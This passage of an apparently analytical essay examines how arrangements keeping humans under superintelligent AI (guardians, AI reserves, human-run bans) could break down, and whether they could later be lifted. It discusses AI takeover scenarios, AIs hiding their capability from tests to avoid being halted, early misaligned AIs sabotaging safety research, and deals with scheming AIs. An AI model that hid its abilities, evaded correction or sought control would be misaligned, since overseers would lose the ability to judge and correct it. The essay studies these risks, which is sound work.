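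He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with him.

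The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. Two bloggers then disagreed about whether to believe him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with all of Amodei's public statements that he knew of. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders made it reasonable to infer that he supported handover.

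Despite the quarrel, Altman, Amodei and Sparrow all reject rule by an AI, even if it ruled well. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Amodei compared it to autocracy, which he thought wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. But Sparrow would stop research that might lead to superintelligence, while Altman's and Amodei's companies are trying to build more powerful AI.

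Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful as long as people can take the tasks back. People in a city full of self-driving cars can still vote to bring back human drivers. But if AI did most of the research, ran the defences and distributed the income, people might keep the legal right to govern without being able to use it. They might not understand what they were voting on. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

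Some people in the industry accept handover only because they see no way to avoid it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called this the "silent consensus" and urged an audience at Harvard to reject it. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He later published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which presents the views as his own rather than OpenAI's. Elon Musk seems more resigned. He repeated his prediction that people will become "like pet Labradors", which is similar to Minsky's prediction about pets, though he also supports linking brains to computers so that humans can keep an advantage.

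Others defend handover on its merits. Teslo quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who says that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that its values were right, he would "rather let it choose its own direction", and humanity's too. Alexander's condition is demanding, but it concerns only the AI's values, so Sparrow's objection would apply even if the AI met it.

Mowshowitz thinks that most AI companies and their leaders know handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. He considers every alternative worse except not building superintelligence. He also discusses the computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal to keep people in charge by monitoring AIs closely. Well-behaved AIs would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world, which amounts to a technology ceiling for AIs instead of people. Mowshowitz objects that this would require capping the speed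 of AI progress, and that Barak has no good way to set the cap.

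## What could make an arrangement break down?

Barak's plan would work only while well-behaved AIs stayed ahead of misaligned ones. Every ceiling, guardian and reserve depends on some condition like this, and for some of them it would have to hold for thousands or even millions of years. Four things could end an arrangement without anyone having agreed to end it:

- People build a rival AI.
- The guardian's aims drift, or it misunderstands what they require.
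- Other AIs compete with the one in charge, so that protecting people becomes a handicap.
- The AI loses its reason to keep people.

### People build a rival

A human-run ban is the arrangement most vulnerable to a rival, because better algorithms keep making it easier for smaller groups to build a dangerous AI. Goertzel's nanny AI is vulnerable too, because it can't raise its own intelligence quickly, so a secret laboratory might build an AI that overtakes it. A superintelligence that kept improving would be much harder to overtake.

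Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes *technological maturity* as the point when civilisation has made every major discovery it will ever make. A guardian that reached this point would already know every weapon and algorithm that people could find, so nothing they rediscovered could surprise it. A human government enforcing a ban on superintelligence would probably take far longer to get there, if it ever did. Until then, it would have to guard against discoveries it couldn't foresee.

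### The guardian's aims drift, or it gets them wrong

Human governments change their aims partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, but an AI needn't die. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how an AI could preserve a set of goals almost indefinitely. They call a feature of the world locked in when its long-run outcome goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain.

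Forethought's essay summarises their method. Suppose a world government wants to preserve a constitution for ever. It could:

1. Build an AI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Give this AI the power to do so, for example by making every military and police robot obey the constitution. The robots would also stop anyone from building disloyal ones.
3. Store copies of the AI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places.
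4. Reload the original regularly to check that later versions, which have learned and changed, still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means.

Copies protect very well against random errors. Suppose a guardian keeps five copies and follows the majority, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks. The chance that three or more are corrupted in the same interval is about one in 100,000.

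But copies don't protect against a mistake in the original. If the builders chose the wrong goal, all five copies would contain it, and every check would restore it. The original might also be a poor judge of a world that had changed drastically. Madison's ghost could explain what he meant by a free press, but he would have no settled view on whether it covers AI-written articles.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a related problem that arises when AI systems help to build their successors. It considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI would never help to trample other countries. Each system could refuse to work on a successor that lacked the same guarantee. If each handover had a 99% chance of preserving the guarantee, its chance of surviving 69 handovers would be about half. The paper warns that this method would deliberately suppress people's ability to correct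 an AI's goals, which is an important safeguard against accidents. Somebody could also use the method to lock in malicious principles.

A guardian AI that has to make more judgements can make more mistakes. A gatekeeper only has to recognise a superintelligence under construction. A Sysop must decide what counts as harm and which programs can suffer, while Goertzel's nanny must interpret seven goals, some of which conflict. A reserve under a misaligned AI may also be vulnerable to drift in the AI's values. If the AI cares about people only slightly, even a small change could remove the concern that keeps them alive.

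### Other AIs compete with the protector

Competition could defeat a guardian even if its aims never changed. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The spread of farming is the main historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. The hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

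An AI that set resources aside for people might fall behind in the same way. Suppose two AIs start out equal and could each grow by 10% a year, but one gives up 1% of its growth to maintain a reserve. It grows by 9.9% a year instead, and after about 760 years its rival is twice as large. If the reserve takes only a billionth of its growth, its rival needs more than seven billion years to become twice as large.

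A reserve that used few resources would therefore barely handicap the AI that kept it in the long run. The danger is greater at the beginning, when the AIs have little besides Earth to build with. An AI that left the forests and oceans alone might fall behind one that used them, and lose the contest before it reached other stars.

Competition can also change what the competitors want. Assadi imagines digital minds that copy themselves and change in ways that make them better at their jobs. If the copies that cared least about people were slightly more productive, they could gradually outnumber the others without anyone deciding to abandon humanity.

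Assadi identifies three things that could stop this process: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or defences so good that each party can ignore its neighbours. If competition inevitably takes over when all three are missing, the chance that it decides the future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no coordination) × P(no strong defence),

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier safeguards are missing. If all three are one half, the result is 12.5%. Assadi recommends no particular figures, and uses the formula to show that someone must be very confident of getting at least one safeguard before dismissing the danger.

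The many-AI system that Peterson and colleagues prefer is the most exposed to competition, so it needs their shared shield. People under one of several misaligned AIs would be exposed to it too. A Sysop or a gatekeeper would have no competitors unless it met aliens, which Robin Hanson expects in roughly a billion years.

But competition can also protect people if the AIs compete to have them.

### The AI loses its reason to keep people

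An AI that keeps people because they are useful may lose its reason to protect them when something more useful comes along, whereas one that values people for their own sake will keep that reason unless its aims change.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, uses a simple economic model with four cases to work out when a selfish AI would treat people tolerably well. The AI's goal is to make paperclips, and it gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which it can either buy from the people who own it or steal.

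If people can punish the AI for stealing, perhaps by fining it or limiting its electricity, it will trade instead whenever it believes they would do so. It will believe this only if punishing a theft would hurt people less than tolerating it. The AI could therefore get away with small thefts.

Now suppose that the AI is too strong to punish, but that people can move some of their production to the territory of another AI that takes less. The first AI can take everything at once and lose much of its later income, or it can "skim", taking little enough that people stay. Let S be its gain in the period when it takes everything, s its gain in each later period, and T its gain in every period if it skims. Its patience, δ, is the value it puts now on one unit of zinc in the next period. It will skim if

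δ ≥ (S − T) ÷ (S − s).

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the threshold is 60 ÷ 90, or about 0.67. An AI that values next year's zinc at more than two-thirds as much as this year's will let people keep enough to make staying worthwhile.

If a single AI rules everywhere, people can't leave. The formula stays the same, but here the AI's income falls after a theft because people who have lost everything have little incentive to produce more. A patient AI would therefore act as what Thompson calls a "rational autocrat" and tax people. It might even commit to a fixed tax rate so that they would invest more. Thompson expects such an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

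Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery. A patient owner would feed, educate and heal its slaves if this let it extract more from them over time. This protects people only as far as their welfare makes them productive, so it does nothing for those too old or ill to work.

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. People could respond by producing only enough for themselves and demanding payment in advance for anything more, since an AI can't steal zinc that nobody has produced. Suppose the AI would gain 20 by trading and 15 by ignoring people. It will pay in advance if zinc delivered later is worth at least 75% (15 ÷ 20) as much to it as zinc delivered now. Otherwise it will leave people alone, living at subsistence level.

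Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But Thompson's model leaves out some things a powerful AI could do, such as forcing people to work or taking back its payment before they had spent it.

The more serious problem is the assumption that a superintelligence would want what people produce. Thompson defends the assumption with comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than people at making zinc, it might gain more by using its thinking for interstellar engineering and leaving the zinc to them.

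A superintelligence wouldn't have to mine the zinc itself, though, because it could build simple machines that needed hardly any of its attention. People also occupy land and use energy, and the AI could give both to the machines. As Yudkowsky pointed out about Freedonia and Sylvania, even when both parties gain from trade, one might gain more by taking the other's land.

Adding this option to Thompson's model can reverse the effect of patience, which protects people only while they are more profitable than whatever could replace them. Suppose the AI collects 40 a year in tax, but could instead pay 200 once to replace people with machines that produce 50 a year from the following year. With δ at 0.9, the extra 10 a year is worth only 90 today, so the AI keeps the people. With δ at 0.99, it is worth 990, so the AI replaces them.

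If human output were worth nothing to the AI, most of the protections in the model would disappear. There would be nothing to tax, rival AIs would have no reason to attract people, and threatening to stop working would have no effect. Thompson suggests that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, and that people might bribe it to stop harming them by accident, for example through pollution, but it is hard to see what they could offer.

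People's labour would protect them only until machines could run the power plants and chip factories. Punishment would still work after that, since it doesn't depend on what people make, but only against an AI that people could hurt. They couldn't hurt a superintelligence, so they would have to rely on its concern for them or on help from another AI.

### How long could an arrangement last?

The simplest way to estimate an arrangement's long-term survival is to assume that the chance of collapse is the same every year. If that chance is *p*, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An arrangement with a 0.1% yearly chance of collapse has about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the yearly chance of collapse would have to be about one in ten million.

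| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | almost nil |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% |

Small risks from different causes roughly add up. If a guardian has a 0.1% yearly chance of losing to a rival and a 0.001% yearly chance of drifting, preventing all drift through perfect error correction would barely reduce its total risk.

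The yearly chance of collapse need not stay constant. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applied the constant-risk model to how often AI agents complete long tasks. He later corrected himself in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Those tasks are weak evidence about guardians, but falling risk would make a guardian much more likely to last. If the chance of collapse began at 0.1% a year and halved at the end of every century, the guardian would have about an 82% chance of lasting forever.

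Forethought's essay gives one reason to expect the risk of breakdown to fall over time. Leaders who are secure for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. If each period had a 10% chance of failure, the arrangement would have about a 17% chance of lasting 17 periods, or more than a million years. If the risk instead stayed at 10% a decade, the chance of lasting even 1,000 years would be about 0.003%.

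Other causes of change might disappear. At technological maturity, no new invention could upset the existing order. Rulers with superintelligent advisers would make fewer mistakes, and a ruler who dominated the world would have no foreign conquest to fear. MacAskill also suggests that rulers could design new beings to support them, and might then not need surveillance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that advanced AI could enforce agreements indefinitely, even if both parties came to regret them.

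A long record of survival would also be evidence that the risk had been low all along. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that things that have lasted longer can have longer expected futures even if their yearly risk is constant, as long as nobody knows what that risk is. If a new guardian is equally likely to have a 1% or a 0.001% yearly chance of collapse, people should initially put its risk for the coming year at about 0.5%. If it lasts 500 years, they can be more than 99% confident that it has the 0.001% risk, and their estimate falls below 0.01% even though the guardian hasn't become any safer.

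Human states haven't generally become safer with age. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied how long hundreds of premodern states lasted. According to Washington State University, a state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. An earlier study of 42 empires found no effect of age, according to Resilience. None of these states had rulers who could live for ever or restore themselves from a copy, so this is better evidence about a human-run ban than about an AI guardian.

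In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson doubts that AI would remove the problem, because large software systems decay too. As programmers keep adapting them to new hardware and demands, the parts become entangled and further changes get harder, until someone has to start from scratch. Legal systems also grow more complicated with age. Hanson asks whether keeping a world government very simple would be enough to prevent this decay. If it would, a gatekeeper with one rule should last longer than a nanny that helps to run the economy.

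In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson adds that immortality doesn't guarantee stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. This is a good objection to relying on immortality alone, but it is weaker against the method in *AGI and Lock-in*, because cities can't consult exact copies of their founders, as that method would allow. But nobody has tested the method on a powerful AI. Hanson also doubts that any one power would get far enough ahead to impose its values on the world.

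Holden Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but he admits in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his main discussion of the subject is "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* compared society to molten glass that might soon set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical blog post, disputes the claims behind this comparison, including the idea that people can shape the values of the future. If they can't, the builders of a guardian AI might preserve something for a very long time without being able to choose what.

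### Which arrangements are most exposed?

The table gives a rough ranking, from most to least exposed. It assumes that each guardian's builders managed to give it the goals they intended. If they did not, the guardian could fail on its first day.

| Arrangement | Most likely cause of breakdown | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-run ban | People build a rival, or governments stop enforcing the ban | Strict monitoring and fewer chips |
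| Reserve kept for human labour | Machines become more profitable than people | An AI that comes to value people for themselves |
| Balance among many AIs | Competition makes protecting people a handicap | A shared shield, or defence that beats attack |
| AI Nanny | A rival gets past its capped intelligence, or it misreads its goals | Good surveillance and reliable correction |
| Reserve kept out of slight concern | The AI's concern drifts or gives way to another aim | Preserved goals, and a reserve that takes few resources |
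| Sysop or protector god | It misjudges what harm or happiness is | Simple rules that people can challenge |
| Gatekeeper | It misjudges what could become a superintelligence | A clear definition and a large head start |

This ranking could easily change. A reserve might outlast a Sysop that had to judge billions of requests a day, if the AI in charge of the reserve never lost its slight concern for people.

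The same things that make an arrangement stable, such as stored copies, loyal robots and the absence of rivals, would preserve a tyranny as well as a fair constitution. Forethought's essay describes a scenario in which Stalin uploads himself and fills the government, the police and the army with his own copies. The gatekeeper comes last in the table, but it wouldn't stop a local dictator. A human-run ban is fragile partly because voters can repeal it, but that power also leaves them freer.

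The longer a guardian lasts, the more it matters that its rules are right. A bad guardian with a one in 1,000 chance of collapsing each year would last about 1,000 years on average, while one with a one in ten million chance would last about ten million years. Builders unsure of the goals they had chosen would have good reason to make their guardian easier to remove, even though this might also make it easier for a rival to remove.

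## Could the limits be lifted later?

Making a guardian easier to remove would let people end it deliberately instead of waiting for it to fail. What they got back would depend on what they had lost. A power that keeps people under a ceiling could return three things:

- Technology: permission to invent, build and own what the ceiling had forbidden.
- Resources: land, energy, matter and computing power.
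- Final authority: the power to make and change the rules, including any rule that could bring the ceiling back.

A gatekeeper AI could return technology and resources and still keep final authority. Suppose it let people build starships and gave them a hundred stars. If it could recall the ships and take back the stars whenever it liked, people would be richer but still at its mercy. The Creek Nation recovered many of its powers on similar terms, since Congress could remove them again.

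Resources can give their owner authority if the owner can defend them. Forethought suggests that star systems might be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, people who owned one and armed it could refuse the guardian's orders. A guardian worried about rival AIs would therefore be most reluctant to give people anything it couldn't take back.

### Why a promise isn't enough

Suppose people ask a guardian to lift its ban on large computers, and promise not to build a rival AI with them. Both sides might gain if people kept this promise, but the guardian can't rely on them to keep it. This is a *commitment problem*, and it arises in four steps:

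1. While the ban lasts, people can't build a rival, so the promise costs them nothing.
2. Once the ban ends, they can, and some will want to, because a rival that served them could give them back control of their future.
3. Their grandchildren, who promised nothing, could build one too.
4. The guardian foresees this and keeps the ban, even if everyone who made the promise was sincere.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power can cause wars in this way, even when both sides know each other's strength and would prefer a settlement. Sometimes the settlement itself shifts power, because a concession makes the other side strong enough to demand more. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, gives the example of the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground would have a decisive advantage. Lifting a technology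 ceiling would be a concession of this kind.

Inspection could make the promise believable. Suppose the guardian values people's extra freedom at five billionths of everything it owns, and a rival would take everything. Under the ban, the chance of a rival is one in a billion. If lifting the ban without inspection raises that chance to one in a million, the guardian's expected loss grows by 999 billionths of what it owns, so it keeps the ban. If inspectors can hold the chance to two in a billion, the expected loss grows by only one billionth, so the guardian lifts the ban.

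Human states find such inspections hard to arrange. Political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it threatens a state's security. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* applies their argument to agreements about AI.

People under a superintelligence would have less to lose from inspection, because it could already defeat them. They might accept inspectors in every laboratory in return for far more technology. But they would gain no authority. The inspectors would still decide whether people had complied, and the deal would last only while people were too weak to expel the inspectors.

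### Dates, tests and gradual release

The simplest plan is to give the limits an end date. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people reauthorise them. The term might be 20 years or a set amount of computation, which could suit a society of fast digital minds. Thomas Jefferson thought that the earth belongs to the living, so every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years.

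Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, is a successful modern example of starting with temporary terms. Its members signed interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

Intelsat's members were independent states that could press one another to keep to the timetable, but nobody could put that pressure on a guardian that controlled the world. Even if Goertzel's nanny kept to its 200-year limit, it would hand control to a more intelligent AI, so final authority wouldn't return to people. Setting an end date also wouldn't remove the danger that justified the ceiling. If people could build a rival as soon as the 200 years ended, the guardian would have a strong reason to stay in control.

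A guardian could instead wait until it judged that people were ready, but it might have trouble telling. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, analyses the reverse case, in which people halt any AI they find to be highly capable. If such AIs are fairly rare and can hide their ability easily enough, all of them hide it, whatever their aims, and the tests reveal nothing. People hoping for release would have a similar motive to look harmless, whether or not they were, so even centuries of good behaviour under observation might tell the guardian little. A superintelligence that could read minds would do better, but it would still decide what counted as ready.

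Supervised enhancement would lift the limits in stages. The guardian might let people become slightly more intelligent, watch what they did, and then allow more. Goldstein says that any compromise allowing AIs limited self-improvement also gives them a limited increase in power, and enhancing people would do the same for them. But Goldstein also cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational parties may still be able to avoid war by bargaining if power shifts continuously. Gradual enhancement might therefore work even if a single large increase would not.

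Lifting the limits becomes difficult near the end. The guardian keeps final authority as long as people are less capable than it is, but if they catch up, they could become the rivals it was supposed to prevent. They might never get that close if the guardian kept improving, and people with as small a share of resources as Nesov expects couldn't catch up anyway.

People might be able to make their promise believable by changing what they want. Forethought expects that digital people could one day rewrite their own preferences, and that some might fix them permanently. An uploaded person could adopt an unshakeable aversion to building a rival AI and let the guardian check the result. The guardian could then safely allow that person much more technology.

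This could also be a disastrous mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems' ability to bind themselves can prevent recourse in high-stakes situations. The same would be true of uploads. If the guardian later turned against them, they would be unable to want the one thing that might stop it.

### Bargaining before power changes hands

In the model of war that Goldstein uses, both sides usually have a reason to settle because fighting destroys things they want. But Goldstein applies the model only to AIs of roughly human-level power. A far stronger AI would lose almost nothing by fighting people, so it would have little reason to settle. People therefore need to bargain before an AI becomes that strong.

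Mohseni works out how much leverage people would need against an AI that doesn't care about them. Their leverage comes from the output the AI would lose without human help and the damage people could do if talks failed. Together, these must exceed the share of resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI.

Suppose people need 10% of all resources, both to be that well off and to keep working productively. If the AI would lose 8% of its output without their help, and they could destroy another 5%, their leverage is 13%. That is more than the 10% they need, so a good deal is possible. Once machines replace their work, only the 5% remains, which isn't enough. If the AI then becomes ten times as productive but people can do no more damage than before, their leverage falls to 0.5%.

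Even with enough leverage, people might not get a good deal. Bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if talks failed, which could be less than they had before AI.

Mohseni recommends setting up ways to hold an AI to its promises while people can still halt the development of stronger AI. If they wait, they will have to negotiate enforcement from a weaker position. The enforcement must also bind an AI that may later be smart enough to get around it.

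Some researchers are already designing deals with AIs too weak to take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying a misaligned AI to reveal its misalignment, or to stop sabotaging safety research. The money would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of it would stay invested until the world is stable and people have better tools for judging whether the AI kept its side of the deal.

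Under such a deal, the AI has to trust a stronger party to keep its promise later. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* explains that this is hard because developers control almost everything the AI sees. In one example, people sincerely offer an AI half of all future resources. The AI might see only a 50% chance that they will keep their word, then halve the value again because it can't fully trust the evidence, which makes the offer worth 12.5% of future resources to it. That might prevent a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success, but not one with a 20% chance.

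After a takeover, people would be the ones who couldn't trust the evidence. An AI that controlled what they saw could pretend to release them, and they might never find out.

Another problem is who has the right to make the promise. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* notes that neither AI companies nor today's population as a whole has the authority to give away the resources of the far future. Similarly, an early AI could promise that people would one day govern themselves again, but a stronger successor with different aims might ignore the promise.

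*A taxonomy of barriers* therefore suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can complete soon. People might do better to ask for evidence of an AI's real aims, which could help them prevent a takeover, than for a promise of release in 200 years.

If an AI agreed to terms and then took power, another powerful AI that cared about people might enforce those terms. Builders might also design the first AI never to want to break its word, which Mohseni counts as a form of alignment. In either case, people would depend on some AI's values, even though the agreement was supposed to protect them from an AI with bad values.

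Forethought describes a more balanced arrangement in which two countries could sign a treaty, build all their police and military AIs to obey it, and verify this by examining the AIs' neural weights. For a similar treaty with a superintelligence, people would have to understand its machines well enough to find any hidden exception to this obedience. They would also have to inspect the machines before the superintelligence took power, because afterwards it could refuse to let them.

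### What a late release would miss

Ord (2020) estimates in *The precipice* that the expansion of the universe removes only about one part in five billion of the resources humanity could reach each year. By this measure, waiting 200 years for release would lose about one part in 25 million. A guardian that counted only this loss would wait another year whenever doing so reduced the chance of losing everything by more than one in five billion, and it might reach the same conclusion every year.

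Ord's figure counts only what is lost to the expansion of the universe. An AI could claim the rest much faster. According to Forethought, minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. The probes would travel at close to the speed of light, and each could carry an AI and machines to build industry. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever reached them first could keep them indefinitely.

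People released later couldn't overtake the AI's probes, because a ship that left ten years after them at the same speed would reach every destination ten years after them. Most of the loss would therefore happen when the AI launched the probes, and releasing people after ten years might recover hardly more than releasing them after ten thousand. People could regain self-rule on Earth, and perhaps in the rest of the Solar System, but nearly everything else would already belong to the AI.

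A well-meaning guardian could order its probes to reserve some stars for people. Ideally it would do this before launch, because a later order would take years to reach even the nearest probes and might never reach the most distant ones.

A human-run ban on AI needn't have this drawback if nobody expanded into space while it lasted. Forethought suggests that new laws or treaties could require international agreement before anyone travelled beyond the Solar System or claimed resources there. Some restrictions might begin only when the space economy reached 1% of Earth's. If people left space unclaimed for 1,000 years, they would lose only about one part in five million of what they could have reached.

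### Which arrangements leave a way back?

| Arrangement | Route to release | What people could regain |
|---|---|---|
| Human-run ban | Governments repeal it | Technology, with most of space perhaps still unclaimed; some humans hold final authority throughout |
| AI Nanny | Its end date | Technology and perhaps resources, but final authority passes to another AI |
| Sysop | It judges that people no longer need it | Final authority; it allows most technology and shares out resources from the start |
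| Gatekeeper | None | Nothing that would let them build a superintelligence |
| Protector god | None that people could use, since they don't know it exists | Whatever it chose to give them |
| Misaligned AI's reserve | The AI's own choice, or earlier terms that something can enforce | Technology if inspection is cheap, probably few resources, and almost certainly not final authority |

A ban run by humans is the limit that could most clearly be lifted later, but only by people who can influence their government. In Tegmark's 1984 scenario, only the rulers could lift it. After a repeal, people might also build a superintelligence and give it the final authority that humans had kept under the ban, which would be a worse loss than the ban itself.

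The gatekeeper blocks all four routes because full self-rule would include the right to build another superintelligence, the one thing it exists to prevent. Its builders could add an exception, perhaps making it step aside if most of humanity voted for that, but anyone who wanted to build a rival would then have a reason to rig the vote.
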